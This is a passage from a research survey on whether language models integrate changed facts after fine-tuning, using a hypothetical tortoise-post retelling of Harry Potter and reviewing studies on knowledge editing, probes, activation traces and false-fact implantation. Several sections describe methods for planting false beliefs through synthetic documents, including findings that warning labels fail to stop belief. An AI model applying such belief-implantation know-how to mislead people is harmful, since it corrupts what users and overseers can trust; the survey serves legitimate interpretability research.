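New News, a dataset built for this comparison, contains 75 hypothetical news items on mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and current events, with five questions about the consequences of each. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and the model must then work out the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Park and colleagues tested six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The two smallest struggled even when the news was in the prompt. The larger ones answered well in that case but poorly after fine-tuning on plain statements of the news.

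Park and colleagues then had each model generate more training text from the news. Paraphrases helped little, paragraphs about its implications helped more, and a method called *Self-QA* helped most. In Self-QA, the model reads a news item and writes questions about it, then answers them in a separate conversation with the news in its prompt. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the questions and answers, without the news. In mathematics and coding, this brought the larger models close to the scores they got with the news in their prompts.

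That result is useful to a developer who wants a model to apply new information, but it is weaker evidence of integration because the training text now contains worked consequences. Park and colleagues measured how closely the generated questions matched the test questions and found them highly similar, though not word for word the same. A model that had already practised several addiplications would only need to do another. In the tortoise test, Self-QA would almost certainly produce a question about how long letters take, and the researcher would have to remove it.

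As training made models better at answering without the news in the prompt, it often made them worse at answering with it, though longer training often reversed this. The prompted score in the formula should therefore come from the original model. If it came from the fine-tuned model and had fallen from 88% to 60%, the gain in the example above would rise from 0.5 to 0.79 even though no answers had improved.

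Park and colleagues also found that models learned almost nothing when the news came at the start of each training conversation. They think this is because the news makes the rest of the conversation easy to predict, which leaves little error for training to correct. A document that opens by announcing that tortoises carry the post may therefore teach the model less than one that only implies it, for example by mentioning a mail carrier's shell.

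Li and Goyal's results were much worse. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on invented news about 1,000 real people, companies, landmarks and other subjects, then asked 6,260 questions, some directly about the updates and others requiring reasoning from them. Every training method scored below 2% on the reasoning questions. The articles described downstream effects for 42% of a sample of 50 updates, so the models failed even though the training text stated some of the consequences.

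This doesn't fit easily with Slocum and colleagues' generality tests, in which models often applied implanted facts to new tasks. The amount of text may explain much of the difference. Li and Goyal used five invented articles per update, mixed with about 48 real ones on the same subject, while Slocum and colleagues used tens of thousands of documents per fact and a much larger model. Indirect questions like the one about shopping in Moscow also don't mention the change, so the model has to recall it unprompted. Most questions about the tortoise post should work that way too.

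### Changes that reach too far

The normalised gain doesn't apply to control questions, because the correct answer is the same before and after the change. The researcher can compare the two scores for those questions instead. The table below gives invented percentages of correct answers for three fine-tuned models.

| Question type | Before | Prompted | Surface edit | Integration | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
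| Direct | 2 | 98 | 96 | 96 | 97 |
| Reworded | 3 | 97 | 80 | 94 | 95 |
| Reversed | 2 | 95 | 35 | 88 | 90 |
| One-step consequence | 12 | 88 | 16 | 74 | 80 |
| Several-step consequence | 10 | 80 | 11 | 59 | 66 |
| Near control | 94 | 93 | 93 | 92 | 58 |
| Distant control | 96 | 96 | 96 | 95 | 88 |

All three models do equally well on direct questions. On one-step consequences, the gain is 0.05 for the surface edit, 0.82 for integration and 0.89 for spillover. The spillover model gains the most because it makes everything at Hogwarts slow, so it is right whenever the correct answer is slow. Its score falls by 36 points on near controls but only 8 on distant ones, such as questions about Harry's school house, so a researcher who tested only distant controls might call the side effects minor.

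Real models do spill over in this way. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. Each text contained one of twelve keywords for a colour, place, job or food. After learning from a fanciful text that people associate joy with the colour vermilion, a model also used "vermilion" for sand, polluted water and human skin. Sun and colleagues measured the leak by comparing the keyword's probability before and after training, averaged over prompts c on the same theme:

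S = average over c of [P_after(keyword | c) / P_before(keyword | c)]

The effect was much weaker on prompts about other themes, such as jobs or countries, though it didn't disappear. For the tortoise test, the prompts should therefore be about animals at Hogwarts, such as what Hagrid keeps behind his hut or what is asleep on the common-room sofa. The researcher should report the probabilities as well as S. If the probability of "tortoise" rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, S is 100, but the model will still hardly ever write it.

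Sun and colleagues could predict the leak before training from the probability the original model gave the keyword in its new context. The leak was substantial when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and small when it was higher. This held for models from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families. "Tortoise" is surely a very surprising next word after "Harry's letter came by", so some leak is likely. However, the study trained each model on a single text, repeated in 20 to 40 consecutive steps, and a varied corpus may behave differently. They also found two ways to cut the leak by 50–95% while the model still learned the new text. One is to rewrite the text so that it leads up to the surprising word more gradually, and the other is to discard the largest changes to the weights.

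*What happens when you train models on false facts* adds statements whose probability should fall. For each of three implanted facts, it used 20 related statements that the fact makes more likely, their 20 negations, and 20 unrelated controls. A new dwarf planet, for example, makes it more likely that schools have updated their science lessons. Linear probes on the activations gave each statement a score between 0 and 1 for how true the model seemed to find it. These are the average changes in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

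| Implanted fact | The fact itself | Related statements | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| False advice on baking cakes | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| A new dwarf planet | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Arithmetic that varies by place | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

Only the claim about arithmetic clearly affected how much the model accepted related statements. The model accepted the baking advice much more than before, but its acceptance of the related statements hardly changed, which is the pattern of a surface edit. In the 3-billion-parameter model, by contrast, the same baking advice raised acceptance of the related statements by 0.27.

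Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the implanted facts. Training on false facts also made the probe worse at separating ordinary truths from falsehoods. In the larger model, the gap between their average scores shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. A general loss of separation raises low scores and lowers high ones, and the related statements whose scores rose most had started low. Negations help to detect this effect because it wouldn't by itself move a statement and its negation in opposite directions from the same starting score. Ordinary questions can be paired in the same way. A model that answers no to "Does the post arrive the same day?" should answer yes to "Does the post take more than a day?" If it has only become more inclined to answer no, it will get the second question wrong.

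### Writing the new answer and choosing it

A model may produce the new answer but prefer the old one when offered both. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, call this *surface compliance*. They took 1,000 questions to which Llama 3 8B had a firm but wrong answer, such as who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene, and used three methods that directly alter selected weights to correct the answers. They then compared what the model wrote with what it chose when the old and new answers were both options.

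| Model | Writes the new answer | Chooses it over the old one |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |

After RLEdit, the model usually wrote the new answer but still usually chose the old one from a list. In one example, about fiction, an edited model writes "DC Universe" but picks its original answer, "New Gods". AlphaEdit passed the test, so surface compliance is a fault of some editing methods, not all. But AlphaEdit did more damage elsewhere, and general benchmark scores fell as the number of edits grew.

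AlphaEdit did poorly, however, when Slocum and colleagues tested whether models applied an edited fact in other tasks. They used a larger model and more complicated facts, so the two results don't conflict. Together, the results suggest that a model can choose a new fact over its rival when offered both and still draw few consequences from it. For the tortoise test, a question that names both animals is easy to add to the direct questions. It can reveal an edit that is even shallower than the direct answers suggest, but it can't replace the questions about windows and farewells.

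### A model that only reads "owl" as "tortoise"

Suppose fine-tuning has stored only the rule that "owl" should be read as "tortoise" wherever an owl carries the post in the retelling. When the model is asked whether a letter from London arrives by dinner, it writes that tortoises carry the post in this version and walk only a few miles a day, so the letter will be late. It can answer every consequence question this way. This *alias strategy* is better than mere renaming, which leaves the tortoises flying through windows, because the model uses what it learned about real tortoises. But the model works out that the post is slow while answering, since fine-tuning stored nothing about slow post in the weights.

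This can reasonably be counted as integration. Most human readers of the retelling also remember that tortoises carry the post and work out the consequences when they matter, rather than memorising a list of them. Storing one fact and deriving the others is also an efficient way to represent a world, and it keeps the consequences consistent with one another.

The case against it is that the model may not apply the rule unless the prompt brings up the post. A question about delivery times does, but a request for a breakfast scene doesn't, so the model may still have letters fall from the ceiling. H&M's shops in Moscow are an example of the same failure. The definition of integration requires the change to hold across tasks, so an alias should count if it works in every task, but not if it works only when a question prompts the model to reason. A cruder alias that replaces owls everywhere would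 fail the near controls, because it would stop wild owls from flying and might even rename the O.W.L. exams.

To help narrow down what the model is doing, the researcher can tell it to reply with one word, without written reasoning, and recalculate the normalised gain with the prompted model under the same restriction. Suppose the prompted model still scores 85%, but the fine-tuned model scores only 25%, from a starting point of 12%. The gain is then 13/73, or about 0.18. The model can make the inference without writing it out when the fact is in the prompt, but not when it also has to recall the fact. If the prompted score also falls sharply, the question is too hard to answer in one word. A high gain is harder to interpret, because the model would give the same answer whether it stored the consequence during training or recalled the tortoise and inferred the delay while computing its reply.

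The studies of new information don't show how well an alias works in practice. Park and colleagues had their models write out their reasoning before answering, so the scores don't distinguish consequences the models had stored from ones they worked out while answering. Li and Goyal tried to train models to look up what they know, using a method called *memory conditioned training*. The model reads its own recollections of a subject before each new document about it, and at test time it writes down what it remembers before answering. This improved results on direct questions by up to 25.4%, but results on indirect questions stayed below 2%. Recalling something about H&M is evidently not enough to answer them, perhaps because the model recalls the company's history and not its departure from Russia.

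Invented creatures rule out one version of the strategy, because a model that has learned about the vennick can't borrow a full set of stored facts by reading "owl" as "vennick". It could still treat the vennick as a mole, though. If it recalls the description correctly and reasons from it in writing, a right answer again doesn't show whether it had stored the consequence. With flightless owls, the model could still store "post owls can't fly" as an isolated rule and reason from it.

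Conflicting cues test whether the model keeps to the change when the prompt contradicts it. Gu and colleagues added a passage supporting the old answer to the prompt. The AlphaEdit model then chose the new answer about 6% of the time, down from 79%, while the unedited model fell from 34% to 14%. A passage supporting a third, false answer lowered the AlphaEdit model's score less, to 54%. Evidence in the prompt could therefore easily override the edited fact, especially when it agreed with what the model had originally learned. But a model should pay some attention to its prompt, and in fiction a paragraph about post owls is a reasonable sign that the question is about the original novels.

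A fairer cue makes clear which version is meant and never contradicts it. The researcher could say that the scene is from the retelling, open it with a high window and a rush of wings outside, and ask the model to continue with the arrival of the morning post. Owls still exist in the retelling, so the wings don't contradict it. In the correct continuation, a tortoise comes in by the door, while a model that reverts to the original story will have the letters dropped from above. The original model, with the universe context in its prompt, should write the same scene for comparison. If it also has the post arrive by air, the cue is too strong. If only the fine-tuned model does so, the change isn't reliable enough to guide the story, however well that model answers questions about it. Success would show that the model applies the change without being asked about it, though a model that applied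 its alias every time would also succeed.

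## Looking for the changed world in the model's activations

A correct answer about late post doesn't show how the model reached it, but a researcher can examine the activations to check whether the model represents the post as slow when no question has mentioned speed. In the closest experiment, described in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small models to answer questions about cities, added invented cities by fine-tuning, and checked whether the new cities were represented in the correct positions on the models' internal map. The results apply to fiction only by analogy, as do those of nearly all the other experiments on activations.

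### A world made of cities

Park separates a world from the text about it. A world W is a set of entities e₁, …, e_N, each with hidden attributes zᵢ. A task T takes the attributes of some entities and returns an answer. For a task about two entities, the answer is

y = T(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The model reads only the entities' names and the answers. It has learned a representation of the world if some probe P recovers the attributes from the model's activations for each entity, M(eᵢ):

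P(M(eᵢ)) ≈ zᵢ for every entity

A *consistent update* adds an entity or changes an existing one's attributes without changing the tasks. The same tasks generate the new answers, so the researcher can calculate the correct response to every question. In the tortoise post, the attributes would include the postal animal's speed, and the tasks would be kinds of question or document, though some of these, such as a breakfast scene, can't be calculated from the animal's speed by a formula.

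Park's world consists of 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The attributes of a city are its coordinates on a flat map, and its name is a random number that reveals nothing about its location. Seven tasks generate the training text:

| Task | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart two cities are |
| Triangle area | The area of the triangle between three cities |
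| Angle | The angle that three cities form |
| Compass | Which of eight directions leads from one city to another |
| Inside | Whether a city lies within the outline around several others |
| Perimeter | The length of the outline through several cities |
| Crossing | Whether the line between two cities crosses the line between two others |

The models have six layers and represent each token with 128 numbers per layer. Park first trained a separate model on each task, with a million examples per task. In the activations, the same cities formed threads in the distance model, a sheet in the angle model, and separate clusters in the compass model. A model trained only on crossing never learned the task, but it succeeded when Park added any other task. In the model trained on all seven tasks, the cities formed a recognisable map of the world, visible in the main directions of variation without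 any probe.

### Comparing two maps

Two networks can store the same map in different orientations, so comparing their activations number by number would be misleading. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the relations between cities instead. Let X be a table with one row of activations per city from one model, and Y the same table from another model. The matrices

K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ

then contain the similarity of every pair of cities in each model. After centring both matrices, which removes what all the cities have in common, the score is

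CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

Here ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The score is 1 if the two arrangements differ only in orientation and overall scale, and 0 if they have nothing in common. If each model stored one number per city, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two sets of numbers.

Excluding the failed crossing models, similarity scores between models trained on different single tasks were as low as 0.48, and the distance model was the least like the others. When Park trained each model on two tasks, every pair of models scored above 0.84, even if they had no task in common. Training on several tasks therefore seems to make models learn more similar maps.

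CKA needs a baseline, however, because *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that even unrelated activations get a positive score. This false similarity grows as the count of numbers per item increases relative to the count of items compared, and searching many layers for the best match raises it further. Park's comparisons should be little affected, because they use 256 numbers for each of more than 4,000 cities and compare the same layer in both models. A comparison of 50 animals in a language model with 4,096 numbers per token would be far less reliable. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeatedly shuffling the order of the items in one table and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled tables produce.

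### Adding Atlantis

Park then added Atlantis, a group of 100 invented cities in the middle of the Atlantic, to the seven-task model's world. This changes none of the old answers, since Paris is as far from Tokyo as before. Each fine-tuning mixture contained:

- 100,000 examples of one task, each with at least one Atlantis city
- 20,000 examples from the original training, to prevent forgetting
- 256 examples of every task without Atlantis, to keep the model answering all seven kinds of question

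If the model keeps a single map and adds Atlantis to it, learning about the new cities through one task should let it answer the other six. Park measured this on a scale where 0 means no improvement on Atlantis and 1 means that the model does as well on Atlantis as on ordinary cities. For tasks with numerical answers, the score is

improvement = log(error before / error after) / log(error before / error on ordinary cities)

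Suppose the error on Atlantis falls from 1,000 to 100, while the error on ordinary cities is 10. The improvement is then log 10 / log 100, or 0.5. This measure resembles the normalised gain for the tortoise questions, but the upper limit there is the prompted score.

Fine-tuning on angles helped with all the other tasks, but fine-tuning on distances only taught the model the distances to Atlantis. Those distances held enough information to locate the new cities, because the distances to three known cities fix a point on a flat map unless the three lie on one line. As in a surface edit, the model learned the trained answers without becoming able to use the new cities in other tasks.

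The CKA scores partly predicted these results. If two tasks had produced similar arrangements in the single-task models, fine-tuning on one tended to help more with the other. This is odd because the fine-tuned model had learned all seven tasks together and seemed to use one map for all of them. Park calls distance a *divergent task*, one that produces an unusual arrangement when a model learns it alone.

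Adding distance examples to another task also did harm. Park fine-tuned models on all 21 pairs of tasks and compared each result with a *best-teacher* expectation:

improvement from tasks j and k together = the larger of the improvements from j alone and k alone

For example, if angles alone gave an improvement of 0.7 on triangle areas and distances alone gave 0, the pair should still give 0.7. Each task kept its full 100,000 examples, so adding a second task didn't reduce the useful data. Every pair that fell clearly short of the expectation included distance.

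### A map that new learning doesn't reach

Park trained a linear probe to read coordinates from the activations for 4,000 ordinary cities, then applied it to Atlantis. This is a stricter test than training a probe on Atlantis itself, because it works only if the model represents the new cities' coordinates in the same way as the old ones'. The probe placed the Atlantis cities fairly close to their true positions when the model had been fine-tuned on the angle and compass tasks, but failed completely when it had been fine-tuned on distance and perimeter. Across the task pairs, errors were nearly ten times as large when the training included distance.

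Park trained another model with Atlantis in its data from the start, to test whether the middle of an ocean is simply difficult to represent. The probe located the invented cities as accurately as any others. The network could therefore represent Atlantis, and the failure came from how fine-tuning added it. A model with about four times as many parameters showed the same harm from distance.

Park concludes that a model can answer questions from a shared map even if training doesn't add new information to that map. Every task that involves Paris can use the same stored location. But when training adjusts the weights to fit new distances, it may store the new cities in directions that the other tasks don't use. In Park's terms, a model can be modular in the forward pass, which computes answers, but not in the backward pass, which determines how to change the weights.

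This explanation fits the results, but Park presents the evidence as correlational and doesn't identify the mechanism. The argument about divergent tasks also rests on one task, distance, since no other task behaved the same way. It is better supported that a good map before fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will add new facts to it. A test that finds a detailed picture of Hogwarts in a model therefore still has to check whether the altered facts become part of that picture.

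Park's method suggests an experiment with the tortoise corpus. A researcher could fine-tune one copy of a model on breakfast scenes, another on school notices and a third on price lists, then test each copy on the kinds of text it hadn't seen. One kind of document might teach the change only for its own format, and might even weaken the effect of the others. Each kind would need to contain enough information to reveal the change. Otherwise, a copy's failure to apply the change to other kinds of text would be very weak evidence that it had learned the change for only one format.

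### Damage to neighbouring facts

Unlike Atlantis, which left every old fact true, the tortoises have to replace the owls. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) studied what happens inside a model when an edit contradicts something it has learned. They trained a two-layer network on 2,048 entities arranged in three different rings. The training text stated which entity lay one to four steps from another in either direction. Before any edits, the network recalled these facts well and could infer some that the text left out, and its activations also formed rings.

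The researchers then used ROME, a method that alters selected weights to change one fact, to give an entity a new neighbour. They compared the distances between all the entities' activations before and after the edit:

R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖

Each D is a table of distances between pairs of entities, and R is 0 if no distance changes. Moving the answer one place along the ring lowered accuracy by about two percentage points on facts that the method was supposed to preserve. Moving it two places lowered accuracy by about 67 points, and moving it three or four places lowered accuracy by about 75. The average R rose from about 1.8 for the smallest move to about 28 for the largest. Nishi and colleagues call this damage *representation shattering*.

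Even correcting facts that the network had learned wrongly reduced accuracy by more than 20 points on average. Across these corrections, R was closely related to the loss of accuracy (r² = 0.905). Varying the size of the edit changed the distortion and the loss together. This supports a causal link, but the edits could have reduced accuracy in some other way, and the researchers don't claim to have proved that the distortion causes the loss.

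Larger models showed a similar pattern. The researchers edited Llama 3 8B's facts about the order of the months, for example by changing the month that comes eight months after January from September to August, July or June. As the errors grew, the ring of months in the activations became more distorted and the model did worse on a general reasoning benchmark.

Replacing owls with tortoises is a large change, since it affects both how fast the post travels and whether it flies. Replacing the owls with pigeons would be a useful comparison because it should require a much smaller change. But ROME and the related methods in this study alter weights directly, and fine-tuning on varied documents may do less damage. Nishi and colleagues mention synthetic document fine-tuning as a promising alternative but didn't test it.

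In the tortoise test, a researcher would also need to calculate R for a different set of entities, namely creatures whose place in the story hasn't changed, such as the cats and toads that pupils bring to school. R counts every movement as distortion, including movement that the new story requires. The postal animal's representation is supposed to move, so it needs a separate measurement.

### Traces of the training text

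A different side effect can make a probe seem to succeed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning on a single subject. They ran both versions on 10,000 ordinary texts that had nothing to do with that subject. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference in activations:

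δ = average of (activations after − activations before)

When the researchers translated δ into likely words, 20% to 80% of the top words were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model. Adding a multiple of δ to the activations also made the model write text like its training documents. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on false baking advice began a text about baking cakes.

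The study covered 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of them trained on synthetic documents about false facts. An AI agent with access to these differences identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. Without that access, an agent did so for only 39%, even though it could send ten times as many prompts.

Minder and colleagues explain the traces as overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can reduce its error by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activations along δ with the original model's values. This made predictions of the training documents worse. It improved predictions of ordinary text in two of the three models, and the result for the third was unclear.

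A model trained on the tortoise corpus could similarly have a faint representation of tortoises in its activations, whatever the text is about. A speed probe would then give lower readings for the post, but also for broomsticks and the Hogwarts Express. Suppose the reading for the post falls by 5 points, while the readings for broomsticks and the train fall by 4. Only 1 point of the change is specific to the post. A researcher who probed only the post would mistake the general drop for evidence that the model had integrated the change to the post.

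The remedy is to mix in ordinary text, as Slocum and colleagues did. Even one ordinary text for every ten synthetic documents greatly reduced the traces. With equal amounts, the agent's average grade never exceeded the grade for naming only the broad subject. But the smallest Llama model also learned the false facts less well with ordinary text added, so a weaker trace may just mean that the model has learned less. The tortoise test should therefore report both the strength of the trace and how well the model learned the altered facts.

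Researchers can also train a language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language, as Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) did in *Activation Oracles*. Their model recovered biographical facts that another model had learned in fine-tuning, even when those facts weren't in the text the other model was reading. For the tortoise post, a researcher could take the fine-tuned model's activations from the start of a breakfast scene and ask the question-answering model which animal is about to bring the letters. The answer would help show what information the fine-tuned model had available before it wrote anything.

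### Which properties to probe

Speed, flight and size are good properties to probe first for the tortoise post. Speed and flight should change, but size should change much less because some pet tortoises weigh about as much as a snowy owl like Harry's. Size can therefore serve as a control. If the probes show large changes in all three, the model may be replacing everything it associates with the postal animal, or the activations may have drifted in general.

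Researchers have long been able to read such properties from language data. *Semantic projection* (2018) describes a method that represents each word as a list of numbers and draws a line from "small" to "big". The position of an animal's word along that line predicts how large people judge the animal to be. The same method also predicts their judgments of animals' intelligence and danger.

Those word lists succeed even though they are fixed and contain no model of an animal's movements, so a successful probe does not by itself show that a language model has one. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that fixed word associations reproduce most of the accuracy of probes for real-world properties such as location and date. Language models do better than this baseline, but their advantage is smallest for ordering items within a group, where a real map or timeline should help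 most. A speed probe should therefore be tested on ranking slow animals against one another as well as on separating tortoises from falcons, and the researcher should report how well fixed word lists do on the same task.

The probes' training examples should describe animals without naming them, for instance as "the animal that builds dams". The researcher could use a few hundred real animals but leave out owls and tortoises. The set needs to include bats and penguins, or the flight probe may only learn to detect birds. It should also include fast animals that can't fly and slow ones that can, so that the speed probe doesn't become a second flight probe. After testing the probes on held-out animals, the researcher can apply them to "the animal that brings Harry's letters in the retelling". The prompt doesn't contain the word "tortoise", so the model has to recall the animal.

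If the change is well integrated, the readings after fine-tuning should be roughly as follows:

| Description | Speed | Flight | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The postal animal in the tortoise retelling | Slow | No | Little change |
| A wild owl in the same retelling | Unchanged | Yes | Unchanged |
| A pupil's cat at Hogwarts | Unchanged | No | Unchanged |
| The postal animal in the vennick retelling | Slow, if the text implies it | No | As described |
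| The postal owl in the flightless-owl retelling | Slow | No | Unchanged |

Researchers should also run the same probes on a model trained on the control corpus, in which owls still carry the post, and on the original model with the universe context in its prompt. If the probes fail even on the prompted model, they may be unsuitable for this kind of description. Another probe, trained on how long journeys and deliveries take, could read the delay from the model's activations on a phrase such as "the letter from London". This would test a consequence for the post as well as a property of owls.

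Models may generalise more easily from some properties than from others. Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested this in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, using facts about a nonexistent novel. In one case, they gave every place an animal emblem that depended on its continent, so all European places had a crab. They fine-tuned models on the emblems of some places without stating the rule, then asked for the emblems of others. Across 70 such relations and eleven models, the models generalised better when a linear probe could read the original relation, such as a place's continent, from their activations before fine-tuning. Within each model, the probe's success correlated with generalisation at 0.87 to 0.92. The model's ability to recall the original relation predicted generalisation less well.

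This is only partly evidence about fiction, because the novel was a frame for new facts and had no familiar version to displace. It suggests measuring how well probes can read speed, flight and size from the original model. If speed is hard to read from the start, the fine-tuned model's failure to infer that post arrives late may be due to how the model stores speed in general rather than to the tortoise corpus.

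### Testing whether the model uses the information

A probe can be accurate even if the model ignores what the probe reads. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how easily this happens with ordinary least squares, which fits a probe by minimising its squared error and nothing else. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ on large weights. For a direction in the activations with variance σ² and covariance c with the property, a probe trained on n examples gives the weight

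w = c / (σ² + λ/n)

Suppose one direction has a variance σ² of 0.0001 and, by chance, a covariance of 0.001 with birth year. Another has a variance of 4 and a real covariance of 1. Without a penalty, their weights are 10 and 0.25, so the chance covariance produces the larger weight. With λ/n = 1, the weights are 0.001 and 0.2.

The researchers tested such probes on Llama 2 7B's information about people's birth years. They took one person born in, say, the 1920s and another born in the 1980s, and copied a single component of the activations from the second person to the first:

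change = (vᵀa_source − vᵀa_base) v

Here v is the probe's direction, and each a is a list of activations. If the model uses that direction for birth years, it should now give the first person a later decade of birth. With the least squares probe, the error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A ridge probe reduced it to 7.1, fairly close to the 6.4 reached by a direction trained specifically to produce the right effect. Testing on held-out data doesn't always reveal the problem. In a small transformer, the least squares probe was more accurate than the ridge probe on held-out data but had almost no effect on the output.

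This matters for Atlantis because Park used least squares probes without a penalty, so the tenfold error could partly come from directions the model doesn't use. Repeating the reconstruction with ridge probes would be a simple check. The failures on other tasks support the same conclusion as the tenfold error, though, and they don't depend on a probe.

For the tortoise post, a researcher could copy the speed component from a falcon to the postal animal while the model continues a scene. If the model uses that component, an urgent letter should now arrive in time. Copying the size component, or a component along a random direction, should have no such effect. The intervention should work for both questions and stories. The researcher should choose the ridge penalty using other animals, to avoid tuning the probe to the expected result.

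*Distributed alignment search*, the technique behind the trained direction for birth years, can also test how a model reasons about categories. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) uses it to find the part of the activations that matters when a model infers that members of a category share its properties. A similar intervention could test whether the model borrows the properties of moles when it reasons about the vennick. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) provides another useful template, using a model trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. The researchers change the taxi's encoded position to a junction next to its destination, then check whether the model's next move completes the journey from there.

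A probe's weights are a poor guide to where to intervene. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a truth probe down into simpler features and found that those closest to the probe's direction weren't necessarily the ones the model used. Interventions changed the model's behaviour almost three times as often when features were selected partly by how active they were. How much a layer changes during fine-tuning can also mislead. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found that the layers that changed most were largely unrelated to those that mattered most for the task. A search for the tortoises should therefore cover many layers and correct for the number of attempts.

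Interventions can also reveal knowledge that a model has stored but can't use. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, taught new biomedical and academic facts to six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models recalled the facts almost perfectly but answered only 5–18% of questions that required chaining two of them. The researchers then copied the activations for the entity in the question from one layer to another within the same model. For Qwen 2.5 7B, this raised accuracy on the chained biomedical questions from 12% to 50%. The model had already stored the information it needed, apparently in layers where its reasoning couldn't use it.

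These figures are an upper limit, because the researchers used the layers that worked best. The method could still help explain a breakfast scene in which letters fall from above as before. If moving the activations for the postal animal to another layer makes a tortoise come in by the door, the model had stored the change but wasn't using it. If no move helps, fine-tuning may never have stored the change in a usable form, though the researcher may have looked in the wrong places.

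Interventions can push activations to values that never occur naturally, making the model respond in ways it otherwise wouldn't. Emneby and colleagues reduced this risk by copying only values that the model had produced for a real person. Using the falcon's value for the tortoise follows the same rule, but a falcon's speed combined with a tortoise's other properties could still be unnatural.

### From small models to large ones

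Distance examples harmed Park's model, but large language models can generalise from training that includes them to questions about geography and food. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and places with names like "City 50337", without ever revealing that this was Paris. The model named the hidden city 56% of the time on average. It also gave a 57% probability to the right local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries. GPT-4 did better on average.

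However, GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris, the hidden city, and had to connect a new name to it, whereas Park's model had to add places that had never existed. City 50337 is therefore more like the tortoise, a known animal, while Atlantis is more like the invented vennick. If the difference carries over to stories, a large model should incorporate a known animal more easily than an invented one.

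In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the hidden-city task and several others with Gemma 3 12B. They found that LoRA fine-tuning often did little more than add a nearly constant vector to the activations, pushing the model towards a concept it already had. They could also train such a vector directly. When they added one only where a city's code name appeared, the model could answer questions about the real city. Similarly, the alias strategy could take the form of one vector that pushes "the postal animal" towards "tortoise", producing many correct consequences without changing how the model represents the rest of Hogwarts.

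Size alone doesn't solve the problem, since models with up to 8 billion parameters still stored facts that they couldn't chain together. Besides being smaller than language models, Park's networks had learned only geometry, and their cities had no descriptions or histories that might help connect a new fact to old ones. A small model's failure is therefore a reason to look for the same failure in a large model, but a poor basis for predicting how often it will occur.

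Neither Atlantis nor the hidden cities required a model to give up an old answer. A researcher could also use Park's framework to move an existing city, which would be closer to replacing the owls. If Paris moved to the middle of the Atlantic, the model would have to change every answer that depended on the city's position but keep the distance from Lyon to Marseille the same.

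## Whether the model keeps the changed story apart from reality

A model can learn everything about the tortoise post and still make mistakes about the real world or the original novels. Someone who has read both versions knows that tortoises carry letters in the retelling, that owls carry them in the original, and that neither animal delivers mail in real Britain. Gerrig and Prentice found that human readers keep such facts only partly separate, so some blurring in a model would be unsurprising. But a model that advises someone to send a real parcel by tortoise has wrongly applied the story to the real world.

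The separation can fail in three ways. The change may *leak into reality*, so that the model treats it as true of the actual world. It may *overwrite the canon*, so that the model puts tortoises in the original novels. Or it may be *tied to the training style*, so that tortoises appear in passages that imitate the retelling, while a plain question about the retelling still gets owls for an answer. Each failure produces its own pattern of answers:

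| Prompt | Correct | Leak into reality | Overwritten canon | Tied to style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which animal carries the post in the retelling? | Tortoise | Tortoise | Tortoise | Owl |
| Which animal carries it in the original novels? | Owl | Owl | Tortoise | Owl |
| Do tortoises carry letters in actual Britain? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Continue a breakfast scene written in the retelling's prose | A tortoise arrives | A tortoise arrives | A tortoise arrives | A tortoise arrives |

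A researcher who reads only breakfast scenes can't detect any of these failures. They can also occur together, so the test needs all the questions.

### Documents marked as false

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that labeling training documents as fiction, the obvious precaution, made almost no difference to what fine-tuned models learned.

Researchers made up six false claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate textbook on the programming language Python. For each claim, they generated varied documents that treated it as true, then added several sentences to the beginning and end of each document warning that the story was fabricated and that nobody should believe it. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a large Qwen model on each claim and asked each copy 50 questions, including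 some meant to detect whether it was only repeating what it had read. The belief rate is the share of answers that treated the claim as true.

| Treatment | Average belief rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Marked documents in the prompt, without training | 15.3% |
| Fine-tuning on marked documents | 88.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the same documents without the marking | 92.4% |

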